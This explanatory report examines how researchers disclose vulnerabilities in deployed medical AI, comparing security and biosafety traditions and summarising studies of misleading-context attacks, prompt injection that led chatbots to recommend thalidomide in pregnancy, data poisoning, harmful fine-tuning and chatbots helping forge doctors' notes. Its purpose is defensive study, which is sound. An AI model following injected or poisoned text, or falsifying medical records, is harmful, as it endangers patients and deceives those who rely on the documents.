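# Disclosing vulnerabilities in deployed medical AI

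## What a vulnerability in medical AI is, and why publishing it is disputed

A vulnerability in a medical AI system is a weakness that lets someone make the system give wrong, unsafe or private output. Researchers look for these weaknesses, and when they find one in deployed medical AI, meaning a system that patients or clinicians already use for health purposes, they have to decide what to make public. Such research is called dual-use because a published account helps developers and hospitals repair the flaw but can also teach someone else to exploit it.

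Manczak, Lin and colleagues had to make such a decision for *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025). They put 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam to five language models, then followed each answer with another message. In some runs, this message was a short passage of medical background that favoured a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, answered 91.2% of the questions correctly at first and 13.5% after the most damaging type of passage.

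The team designed the passages to be medically accurate and to mislead only through the selection and framing of statements. They acknowledged in the paper's ethics statement that adversaries could exploit their findings, but published anyway, with data and code, because they thought open documentation was essential for building defences. A more cautious team might have withheld the code or notified the developers some months before publishing. Which course is better depends partly on the kind of flaw.

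### How added text changes a medical answer

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on language models, which handle text in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. The model uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks a probable piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Small (2026) points out in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions* that the result is a likely response, not necessarily a correct one. On standard exam questions, the likely response is usually also correct, presumably because the training text contains a great deal of sound medicine.

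The model's input includes the patient's question, earlier turns of the conversation, any test result the patient uploads and any web page the system fetches. Developers label the source of each part and train models to treat the parts differently, but the model processes the labels and the text together, and no step checks the text against the facts of the case. Anyone who supplies part of the input therefore has some influence over the answer. In prompt injection, someone other than the legitimate user or operator places instructions in the input, for instance inside a document that the system will read. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later gives wrong answers. A group of radiologists counted data poisoning among the threats to health care, according to the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 press release *Special Report Highlights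 LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology*.

Researchers test how far text can move a model's answer by introducing an intervention, a change to the text, images or data that the model receives, and checking whether the answer shifts. Manczak and colleagues write the ordinary exchange of question and answer as Q → A. A single-turn test alters the question before the model has answered, written I(Q) → A′. A multi-turn test lets the model answer first and intervenes afterwards, written Q → A → I(Q) → A₁. The multi-turn tests lowered accuracy far more, even though the model's own answer, usually the right one, was already part of the text by the time of the intervention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the multi-turn tests; the third and fourth columns average several versions of each intervention.

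| Model | Unmodified question | After a suggested wrong answer | After added medical context | After the most damaging context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 87.0 | 50.1 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 54.2 | 40.0 | 20.7 |

OpenAI's two GPT models kept nearly all their accuracy when a message claimed that a colleague or an answer key favoured another option. Background information that never told them to switch answers cut their scores by a third to almost a half. Neutral requests to reconsider had little effect on four of the five models, so the extra turn alone does not explain the fall. Added context also lowered accuracy more on questions about patient care than on questions about basic science.

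Manczak and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because real consultations bring further complications, but that seems too confident. A multiple-choice format forces the model to name one option, whereas in conversation it could hedge or ask for another test. They also concede that the format may miss much of open-ended dialogue. The experiment does show that a passage can often overturn answers the model would otherwise get right.

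### Errors, vulnerabilities and shared flaws

The 8.8% of questions that Claude Sonnet 4 missed before anyone interfered were ordinary errors. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, cites definitions of a vulnerability from the US standards institute NIST, one of which describes a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Nobody chooses which patient gets an ordinary error, but someone who knows of a vulnerability can cause a wrong answer in a case they choose.

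The distinction is less clear in practice. One of the neutral requests, which asked the model to discard unsupported assumptions and contained no misleading material, still lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score to 69.6%. A worried patient who pastes a one-sided article into a chat can cause the same failure as an attacker without intending to. We can therefore learn something about accidents from research on deliberate manipulation, which is one reason to do it.

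The number of systems that share a flaw also matters. Some flaws affect only one product. For example, a misconfigured hospital chat application might show one patient's record to another. RSNA separates flaws like this, in the systems around a model, from flaws inside the model. A misconfigured service has an owner who can fix it. The weakness that Manczak and colleagues measured has no single owner, since all five models they tested, from three developers, lost on average more than 30% of their baseline accuracy when context was added. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale, from a test of 11 model configurations on 10,932 medical questions and 48,889 pairings of a misleading context with an answer option. Mean accuracy fell from 71.1% on the original questions to 38.0% with misleading context, and the attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time.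 A weakness this widespread probably comes from how developers build and train language models in general, in which case a report to one company will not remove it.

### Where patients and clinicians use these systems

Consumer chatbots reach the most people. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health Can Be Linked With Medical Records, Wellness Apps* (2026). In July, the company opened a health section to users in the United States, who can connect Apple Health and supported medical records to it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In fine print that Small quotes, OpenAI said the January version was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A disclaimer does not change what people ask, so a general chatbot counts as deployed medical AI whenever people take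 medical advice from it. When users connect their records, a flaw can expose more private information, and more text written by other people enters the model's input.

Clinicians also use language models to draft notes from consultations, and RSNA lists decision support, analysing patient data and simplifying medical jargon for patients as further uses. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that a pilot programme in Utah lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A flaw can be more serious in these uses than in a chat, where a sceptical reader may catch a wrong answer. An error in a note can affect the care of a patient who never saw the exchange.

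### Disclosure in computer security

Researchers who find flaws in medical AI draw on older traditions from computer security and the life sciences. The security debate goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when locksmiths argued over whether the public should learn the weaknesses of locks.

Before 1993, details of software flaws circulated largely on closed mailing lists of experts and in academic papers. That year Bugtraq opened, a mailing list where anyone could read and discuss them. It became the best-known forum for full disclosure, which strictly means publishing all details of a flaw immediately, whether or not anyone has fixed it. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that maintained the list, argued that attackers often know about a flaw for months before an honest finder reports it, so secrecy keeps mainly the defenders in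 ignorance. Critics replied that publication armed attackers faster than overworked administrators could respond. Rauch granted that dangerous code would reach some irresponsible people. He also used "full disclosure" more loosely than his critics did, and noted that many who posted to Bugtraq told the vendor first.

That habit became a rule with a deadline when Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. It would change the schedule if attacks were under way, if the threat was especially serious or trivial, or if the fix required changing an established standard. The period between the private report and publication is called an embargo. A fixed embargo gives the vendor time to fix the vulnerability and a reason to do so promptly.

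Many vendors called their preferred arrangement "responsible disclosure". Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced that term with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, or a go-between such as CERT/CC, and publishes after an agreed or announced delay. Microsoft wanted the delay to last until the vendor had a chance to offer tested updates or workarounds, mainly because, in its experience, releasing details makes exploitation significantly more likely. The company gave no figures, and as a vendor it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

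The term "responsible disclosure" fell out of use because vendors and finders disagreed about what was responsible. According to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, vendors thought it irresponsible to publish a flaw without a patch, while finders thought it irresponsible to leave a flaw unrepaired. The practice is now called "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", but security researchers still disagree about when to publish, how much detail to include and who should receive it.

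### Review in the life sciences

In biology, the hazard may not exist until researchers create it, so oversight of their work starts earlier. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) trace the American system to the Fink Report, a 2004 National Research Council study that recommended review for "experiments of concern". A federal advisory board then helped establish the category "dual use research of concern", and government policies followed in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. President Trump rescinded the 2024 policy by executive order in 2025.

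The current U.S. rules, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), prohibit federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work with a biological agent that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. If a project might come close to meeting that definition, the investigator and the institution must write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and an independent body reviews both before an agency funds the work. The main American check therefore now comes before the experiment. Review before publication is largely up to the journals, which "should consider" setting up procedures for it, and editors could subject a manuscript to more than ordinary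 peer review.

The prohibition does not cover most purely computational research, and testing a chatbot involves no biological agent. Medical AI researchers can adopt the method, but the policy does not require them to.

### Why neither tradition fits

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to release a fix. In ordinary software, a flaw often sits in particular lines of code, which an engineer can rewrite and test. A language model computes its answer from millions or billions of numbers, and no single one contains the mistake. The developer can train the model further, filter its input or change its standing instructions. These measures may make bad answers rarer, but there is no obvious point at which the flaw is gone. Manczak and colleagues propose remedies of this kind, such as training on adversarial conversations or flagging large shifts in an answer for human review.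 Their results for GPT-4.1 suggest that such progress can be uneven. Wrong suggestions in the opening question reduced its accuracy by only 0.4%, while a misleading passage in a later turn, presented as something the user had looked up, reduced it by 48.3%.

Without a patch, an embargo has no obvious end date. A flaw shared by several developers' models makes an embargo harder to manage, because the finder must decide how many developers to tell, and each one told could leak it. The finder may also not know everyone who needs to act. Google, for instance, offers its MedGemma models for download, and a hospital that runs its own copy keeps the old behaviour until it installs a new version.

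The argument for full disclosure applies poorly to patients. Rauch defended full disclosure as a way to arm "the security-conscious", who could audit their networks or install a workaround. Patients can do neither. They cannot see all the text that reaches the model, and some will have turned to a chatbot because they could not get to a doctor. One goal of the international standard on disclosure, which CERT/CC quotes, is to give users enough information to evaluate their own risk. A hospital's security staff can use such information, but patients can probably make little use of the technical detail that would help an attacker most. A plain warning can be of some use to them, perhaps by leading them to distrust an answer that changed after an article was added to the chat.

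Prior review on the biological model has the reverse problem. Refusing to fund an enhanced virus may prevent it from ever existing, but a chatbot's weakness already exists, and anyone with an account may find it. Stopping the research would therefore leave patients exposed and their doctors uninformed. Review also requires clear definitions. At a workshop that Gillum and colleagues held in October 2024, 45 biosafety professionals and other research staff discussed that year's policy, and participants complained that its undefined terms left them unsure which research it covered. A committee asked to rule on "dangerous" medical AI research would need better definitions. The practice that carries over most easily is asking about harm before the work starts, while researchers can still choose not to create the most harmful material.

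### The order of decisions

CERT/CC describes disclosure as a cycle of two questions, how to act on what one knows about a flaw and whom to inform next, which ends when no useful action or contact remains. For a flaw in medical AI, these questions start before the team that finds it has much to disclose. The team first assesses who could exploit the flaw, what access they would need and how badly patients could be harmed. It then designs tests that use medically accurate interventions to demonstrate the flaw without producing harmful medical material. Once it has results, it weighs the benefits of publishing against the risk of misuse, and privately reports the flaw to those who can repair it or protect patients from it. Next it decides what to release. It may publish the findings first and release the code, data or prompts later or only to vetted people. Last, it checks whether the repair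 worked and whether anyone misused what it published.

Real cases will not always follow this order. A developer's reply can reopen the assessment, and signs of an ongoing attack can bring publication forward. CERT/CC in 2000 and Microsoft in 2010 both made an exception for such attacks in their policies.

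## Working out who could exploit the flaw and how badly

A team considering disclosure usually knows how often a manipulation worked on the models it tested, but it needs to know more to decide whom to tell and how urgently. Patients come to harm only if someone can manipulate a system in real use and a person then acts on the wrong answer. Five questions help a team judge how likely such harm is and how bad it would be.

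1. What access does the attacker need? Some manipulations take only a chatbot account. Others take a job in a hospital's imaging department or control over the model's training.
2. Who would suffer the harm? A user who talks a chatbot into bad advice mostly endangers themselves, while someone who plants text in a shared guideline endangers strangers. Severity also counts, since an unnecessary scan does less damage than a birth defect.
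3. How many people could one attack reach? Hidden text in one chat affects one patient. A corrupted model affects the patients of every hospital that installs it.
4. How easily would clinicians notice? A doctor will probably catch a plainly forbidden drug, but may not catch a model that orders slightly too many scans. In a consumer chat, no clinician sees the answer at all.
5. Can anyone repair the flaw? The team needs to know who could do it, and whether the repair would remove the weakness or only close one route to it.

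Few flaws look equally bad on all five factors. Not many people can tamper with a model's training data, for example, but someone who can may affect every patient whose scan the model analyzes.

### Seven kinds of flaw

In a misleading conversation, the misleading text comes from the user, as in the tests by Manczak and colleagues, while in prompt injection it comes from someone else. In data poisoning, an honest developer trains the model on bad data. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker takes a finished model and trains it further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who can download a model can fine-tune it and pass the result on.

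An altered image contains small changes that make an image-reading model misclassify it. Leakage is the release of a patient's private information. A falsified medical record contains false details, such as a false name or diagnosis. One AI system may help to produce the record, and another may later read it.

| Kind of flaw | Access needed | Who suffers | Reach of one attack | Would a clinician notice? | Repair |
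|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading conversation | Ordinary chat account | Mostly the user | One conversation, unless the misleading text circulates | Often no clinician is present | Partial, through further training |
| Prompt injection | Control of some text the system reads | Patients who rely on the answer | One patient, or everyone whose case draws on a shared document | Hard if the text resembles a clinical opinion | Developers can close some routes |
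| Data poisoning | Usually an insider who contributes data | Patients, perhaps of one group | Every patient of the trained model | Hard, since errors resemble ordinary bias | Retraining on clean data, once someone finds the cause |
| Harmful fine-tuning | A model to retrain, and users who adopt it | Patients of those users | Every patient of that copy | Hard, since exam scores barely move | Replacing the copy |
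| Altered images | Control of the image before the model reads it | The patient, or an insurer | Usually one case | Not by looking at the image | Partial |
| Leakage of patient data | Varies from a chat account to a connected record system | The person whose data leaks | One record or a whole database | Unlikely, since care looks normal | Good for faulty access controls, poor for memorised data |
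| Falsified medical records | Chat account and a template | Employers, schools, insurers; patients if the record guides care | One document | Lay reviewers mostly do not | Checking with the issuing clinic |

The entries on reach and repair are mostly judgements based on how the systems work, since few researchers have measured either. There is more evidence on access and the size of the effect, and some of the most striking figures are for prompt injection.

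### Prompt injection in simulated consultations

In December 2025, *JAMA Network Open* published Lee, Jun and colleagues' *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a controlled test. The researchers wrote 12 clinical scenarios, and five clinicians graded the harm that bad advice would do in each. The mildest scenario involved recommending red ginseng for diabetes. The worst included recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

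The team turned each scenario into a six-turn conversation. The patient described a complaint, asked for treatment at the third turn, received the main recommendation at the fourth and then asked about safety. In half of the runs, software added hidden text to the patient's third message. This text fit the patient's circumstances in the milder scenarios and cited fabricated research or guidelines in the most dangerous ones. The team ran every scenario three times with the hidden text and three times without it on each of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), for a total of 216 dialogues.

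With hidden text injected, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%). Without the injection, they did so in 4 of 108 (3.7%), so it caused nearly all the failures. With it, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed in every dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%).

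Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 91.7%, or 33 of 36 dialogues, for the extremely harmful scenarios. This is probably an error, because their list has five such scenarios, which makes 45 dialogues, and four in the next category down, which makes 36. The results for the two categories seem to have been swapped. The only resistance they describe in the top category is Claude 3 Haiku's three refusals to recommend thalidomide, which would give a success rate of 42 of 45, or 93.3%. The difference is small, but it matters to anyone quoting the figure.

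The team then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models in October 2025, with a refined injection in the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in five runs out of five, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four out of five. None of them recommended it without the injection. This is good evidence that the larger models were vulnerable, but five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the injection works. A model that recommended the drug 60% of the time would do so in all five runs in about 8% of such tests. The test also doesn't show whether the injection would work on these models in the other eleven scenarios.

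### How realistic the assumed access is

The attacker in this study can change a patient's message after the patient sends it and before the model receives it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a compromised browser extension or plug-in could do this, and they simulated such code in the October test. Malicious extensions exist, so the scenario is possible. But the paper's broader statement that prompt injection needs "no privileged access" fits this setup poorly, because the attacker first has to get code onto the patient's device or into software between the patient and the model.

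An attacker with that much control may not need the model's weakness, because code that can rewrite the patient's question can often rewrite the answer on the screen too. Improving the model would not prevent that. The injection does give the attacker one advantage, since the model's replies to follow-up questions will also support the bad advice. Even so, much of the risk in this scenario comes from the compromised browser, which the browser's maker or the patient is better able to fix than the model's developer.

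The results would matter more if the same text worked from a place that outsiders can easily reach, such as a web page or a document the system retrieves. Lee and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of such routes but did not test them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a useful standard, from a test by the AI security company Gray Swan on 85 tasks for coding and personal assistants. Gray Swan accepted a location for injected text only if arbitrary malicious actors could reasonably reach it. A team that finds a flaw in a medical AI system could apply the same rule before calling an attack realistic.

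Outsiders who plant text also cannot control whether or when a system will read it, as *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out. A false guideline on an obscure website may never affect a patient's care. Text planted in a hospital's systems is more likely to, because clinicians routinely copy passages from earlier notes into new ones, but planting it there usually requires an account or a compromised supplier.

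Sometimes an attacker's route is easy to remove. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes a medical application that included parts of a user's request in the model's instructions, and a logged-in user could alter those parts on their own computer. A redesigned version kept everything supplied by the user's computer out of the instructions, which prevented the attack without requiring a more resistant model. A private report to the owner works best for this kind of flaw.

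### Models altered before anyone uses them

An attacker who alters the system does not have to reach each patient separately. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied two ways of altering a system. They used 1,200 hospital discharge notes from a public research database, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

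The first way was to add hidden instructions. Many health chatbots are commercial models that receive a third party's instructions before the user's question, and users normally cannot see those instructions. The second was to fine-tune the model on examples of bad advice. The tasks covered prevention (whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine), treatment (which drugs to prescribe) and diagnosis (which tests to order). The table gives the percentage of notes for which the May 2024 version of GPT-4o made each recommendation.

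| Recommendation | Unaltered model | Hidden instructions | Fine-tuned on clean examples | Fine-tuned on poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1 | 6.5 | 99.5 | 20.4 |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 60.2 |
| MRI scan | 29.9 | 93.5 | 45.5 | 97.0 |

Fine-tuning on clean data also changed the advice somewhat, so the clean fine-tuned model is the fairer baseline for the last column. Even against that baseline, the effect of the poison is very large. GPT-4 (April 2024 version), Llama-3.3 70B and several older open models showed similar shifts.

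The poisoned models nevertheless kept most of their scores on standard medical exams. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.8% after clean training on the drug task and 80.2% after poisoned training. On PubMedQA, which draws on research abstracts, the same two models scored 67.7% and 61.2%, a gap about three times its standard error, so Yang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the differences negligible. But a hospital would have no cleanly trained version to compare with, so the poisoned model's respectable scores would give it no obvious reason for suspicion.

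Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result earlier, in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They implanted false medical facts in a model by changing about 1.1% of its weights, the numbers from which it computes its answers. They tested 1,025 such facts on open models of the time, including GPT-J, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The models repeated the false facts even when the team reworded the question, and they still predicted text in general as well as before. Together, the two papers make a strong case that an ordinary exam cannot show that a model is free of tampering, so a buyer also has to know where the model came from.

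Anyone can retrain an open model, but an attacker who does so still needs a hospital to choose that copy over the original. Yang and colleagues mention drug companies and health care providers among those who might have a motive, and they advise hospitals to use fine-tuned models only from trusted sources. The hidden-instruction attack is easier, because a company that builds a health chatbot already controls its instructions. If that company is the attacker, reporting the flaw to it privately would achieve nothing.

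### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) draws on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model, typically with success rates of at least 60%. According to this analysis, success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the training set. An attacker might therefore need only 250 images in a collection of a million, or 0.025%. A radiology technician or data analyst could add that many during ordinary work.

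Yang and colleagues seem to have found something different. Their attacks grew stronger as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the training examples were poisoned. This is probably because the attacks had different aims. The success rates in Abtahi's review are for inputs that contain a trigger, a cue the attacker chose in advance, whereas Yang's team tried to change the advice for patients in general. Training a model to respond wrongly to one cue probably takes fewer examples, and the model looks normal the rest of the time. The harm is limited to cases that contain the cue, but there could still be many of these if the cue is common, such as a patient's age group.

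The lower figure calls for some caution because many of the experiments behind it used standard laboratory collections of images or text, and only some used hospital data. Abtahi also constructed eight hypothetical attack scenarios, ranging from a corrupted pneumonia detector to a poisoned model that a vendor sells to between 50 and 200 institutions. Abtahi assigns medium confidence to five of them and low confidence to three. The estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is based on expert judgement rather than measurement of real cases.

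The reasons for expecting slow detection are more persuasive than the exact number of months it is estimated to take. If a model misses disease more often in one group of patients, staff may mistake this for a familiar health disparity. Individual clinicians see too few cases to notice the pattern. Finding the cause would require comparing many patients' records, and privacy laws in the United States and the European Union make hospitals wary of doing that.

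### Altered images, leaked data and falsified notes

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites 2019 work by Finlayson and colleagues showing that image changes too small for a clinician to see could mislead medical models. The attacker needed partial knowledge of the model and its data. One plausible motive is insurance fraud. In that case, the person who submits the image also gains from the error, so the access is quite realistic. However, the attacker has to prepare each claim, and the direct victim is the insurer.

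*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, in a large set of tests, privacy violations by medical agents, systems that can look up records and take actions, were comparatively difficult to induce even with optimised attacks. A low success rate is less reassuring here than for wrong advice, because nobody can make a disclosed diagnosis private again, whereas a hospital can correct a wrong recommendation before treatment. A single successful attack may also expose many records.

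Record falsification differs from the other flaws because the user wants the false output. In the July 2026 study *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav made 6,300 attempts to get three commercial systems to change names, dates or diagnoses on ten templates for doctors' excuse notes. Gemini 2.5 refused none, GPT-image-1.5 refused 3.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 66.0%. Claude's refusal rate ranged from 7% to 100% depending on the document's format, so its safeguard probably responded more to the document's appearance than to the request's purpose.

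Models that complied did not always produce a usable forgery. When editing images, GPT-image-1.5 made the requested change correctly in 94.7% of cases but altered something else in about a third. Gemini 2.5 made the change correctly in only 36.6%. The researchers then picked fakes with the right change and no other visible edits, mixed them with unmodified note templates and showed them to online participants playing teaching assistants. The 116 participants who passed an attention check flagged 35.9% of the fakes as suspicious. The published precision implies that they also flagged about 44% of the unmodified notes, so they were worse than chance at telling the two apart.

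This evidence suggests only that lay people cannot reliably recognise a good forged excuse note and that chatbots make one easier to produce. People could already forge notes with image-editing software, so the added risk comes mainly from speed and convenience. Yadav and Yadav did not test prescriptions or laboratory reports, and no clinician reviewed the notes for signs of tampering in a real chart. If a forged document did enter a patient's record, a model that read it could treat the false diagnosis as fact. The forgery would then work as a prompt injection and could harm someone other than an employer or university.

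### Newer models and partial repairs

The evidence so far gives a team little reason to expect that the next generation of models will remove the flaw before anyone exploits it. Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 70B more susceptible than its Llama-2 predecessors. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports that newer generations of models were more useful for clinical tasks, but their security stayed largely the same.

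Rewording the input before the model reads it is a partial defence. On GPT-4o, it lowered the success of both of Yang's attacks, by an average of 33% for hidden instructions and 43% for fine-tuning. It helped Llama-3.3 70B much less, and an attacker could avoid most of the effect by including reworded examples in the training data.

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested prompt injection on systems in which several language-model agents discuss a case before deciding. Adding one misleading passage to the record turned between 21.7% and 60.9% of correct answers into the attacker's chosen wrong answer, depending on the system and whether it ran on Qwen3.8-27B or Llama-3.3-70B. Discussion among the agents gave no consistent protection, presumably because they all read the same corrupted record. The best existing defences stopped explicit instructions, but a note claiming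 expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. A clinician would also find such a note hard to spot, because it looks like something a colleague might have written.

When the team asked the same models to check the injected text against the patient's symptoms and test results, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where they had previously followed it. The proposed defence uses this ability. It separates the patient's findings from the opinions in the record, checks each opinion against the findings and removes those that fail. On the exam questions, this cut the attacks' success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4% with little loss of accuracy. On free-text recommendations, the share of harmful answers fell less, from roughly 27–33% to 12–20%.

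The designers ran these tests themselves, and independent teams may find attacks that get through more often. Still, the results suggest that a developer or hospital can reduce the flaw without retraining the model. A team answering the fifth question can therefore report a partial repair for some kinds of injection and name the people who would have to install it.

### Why a high success rate does not mean high risk

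Sakib and colleagues put misleading text into every record they attacked and did not study how it would get there. That is a sensible way to test a defence, but it leaves out most of what decides the risk. For one patient's question, the chance of harm is roughly the product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(text gets in) × P(system reads it) × P(dangerous answer, given that it reads it) × P(someone acts on the answer)

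Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A laboratory success rate estimates only the third probability, and sometimes not even that, because researchers count different things as success. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) counts an attack as successful when an ordinary user gets the model to state, for example, an explicit dose, even with a disclaimer. A correct dose would apparently count too. A success by this definition shows that a safeguard failed, but not that a patient would come to harm.

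Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, graded models' answers to injected medical questions from 0 to 4 for clinical harm and counted grades of 2 or more as successful attacks. When the misleading text was in a retrieved document, attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded 53.1% of the time, and 7.8% of its answers reached grade 3, the threshold for severe harm. For MedGemma 27B, the figures were 56.2% and 26.6%. The success rates were close, but severe harm was more than three times as common with MedGemma, which a comparison by success rate alone would miss.

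The exact values are uncertain because a model, Qwen-2.5-72B itself, did the grading, and the researchers counted its unreadable verdicts as unsafe. The figures also apply only if the first two steps have succeeded and the system has retrieved the planted document.

Those steps can change the result substantially. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a planted document is in a hospital's library, the system retrieves it for one question in 1,000, and a clinician stops half of the dangerous answers. Using the 7.8% figure, the team would estimate that about 4 questions in 100,000 lead to harm. If it mistakenly used the 53.1% success rate, the estimate would be about 27. If the attacker had only a 1% chance of getting the document into the library, both estimates would be a hundred times smaller.

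A rare failure can be serious when many people use a system. If a flaw caused ChatGPT to give dangerous advice to one in a million of the 230 million people who ask it about health each week, about 230 people would receive that advice weekly. A test with 10,000 questions would probably miss the flaw.

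## Designing tests that do not create harmful medical material

To show that text can mislead a medical AI system, researchers need misleading passages. A test on a thousand questions can produce several thousand, each favouring a wrong diagnosis or treatment. If the team publishes its data, people may copy those passages, and companies may collect them from the web to train new models. The team can limit the damage by deciding in advance what the material may contain and where it may go.

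Manczak and colleagues restricted the content, because they did not want to hand anyone ready-made misinformation.

### The requirements in MedQA-Followup

GPT-4.1 wrote the most damaging passages in the MedQA-Followup test. For each exam question, it picked the most plausible wrong option and then wrote four to ten sentences supporting it, subject to three requirements.

1. It had to be medically accurate.
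2. It could not contradict the correct answer. A passage could describe a rival diagnosis, for example, but could not claim that the right one was wrong.
3. It had to give plausible clinical reasoning, of the kind a colleague or a reference work might offer.

The first two requirements limit the harm a passage could do outside the test. The third makes the passage more persuasive, which is necessary for the experiment, but an attacker would also want it.

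True statements can mislead. For example, a question about a young patient whose chest pain comes from anxiety could come with a passage that lists the ways heart disease causes chest pain and explains why doctors should not miss it. The passage may be entirely true, but a reader still has to notice that it does not fit the patient.

The team presented these passages either as additional context or as relevant information that the user had found. The second version imitates a system that retrieves documents before it answers. Other messages contained no medical content and claimed that someone favoured a wrong option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each type of message.

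| Message after the first answer | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Passage offered as additional context | 29.9 | 49.0 |
| Passage offered as information the user had found | 13.5 | 47.8 |
| Several colleagues chose a wrong option | 69.0 | 93.0 |
| A senior clinician favours a wrong option | 54.0 | 92.0 |
| An answer checker expects a wrong option | 31.7 | 85.4 |
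| Average of all five kinds of wrong suggestion | 48.6 | 89.5 |

The tested models were the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude's extended reasoning mode turned off. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how newer systems would score.

Anyone repeating the test on newer models would also need to copy the setup closely. In these runs, both models had a standing instruction to put the truth and the patient's wellbeing first. When shown the passage the user had supposedly found, GPT-4.1 answered 47.8% of questions correctly with the instruction and 32.6% without it. That difference of 15 percentage points is hard to dismiss. Manczak and colleagues write that the instruction does not significantly influence performance, which is fair only for the unmodified questions.

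### What the accuracy requirement achieves

The accuracy requirement did not weaken the test. For all five models, the most damaging passage lowered accuracy more than the most damaging wrong suggestion did.

MedQA-Followup shows that researchers can demonstrate a severe weakness without asking for false medical statements. It does not show that true statements mislead models better than false ones. The wrong suggestions were one or two sentences long and named a wrong option at random, while the passages were longer and supported the most tempting wrong option. Either difference could explain much of the gap. A fair comparison would need two passages of the same length supporting the same option, one accurate and one containing a false statement, and MedQA-Followup has no such pair.

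The benefit of using true passages in tests is clearest if one leaks. A reader who finds a true paragraph about heart disease learns something they could have read in a textbook, and a model later trained on it learns nothing false. A paragraph recommending a dangerous dose could hurt a reader directly and corrupt a model trained on it.

Requiring test material to be accurate makes it safer to handle, but gives much less protection against someone who copies the method. The finding that selective but accurate text can overturn a correct answer is useful to an attacker, and may be more useful than a similar finding about false text, partly because accurate text is hard to filter. A filter that compares each statement with a medical reference work would let an accurate passage through. To stop it, the filter would have to do the harder task of judging whether the passage applies to the patient.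 The defence that Sakib and colleagues tested works roughly this way.

The safeguard also narrows what the test can measure. Real misinformation often contains falsehoods, such as a guideline that no medical body issued, and a team that uses only accurate text cannot say how a model would respond to these. Lee and colleagues used fabricated evidence in favour of thalidomide in pregnancy, and they probably could not have made a convincing case for the drug with true statements alone.

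### Whether the passages were accurate

Manczak and colleagues relied on GPT-4.1 to meet the requirements. In their instructions for writing the passages, given in the paper's appendix, they asked the model for factual medical information that strengthens the case for the wrong option, but did not tell it which answer was correct or to avoid contradicting that answer. They do not report having clinicians review the passages.

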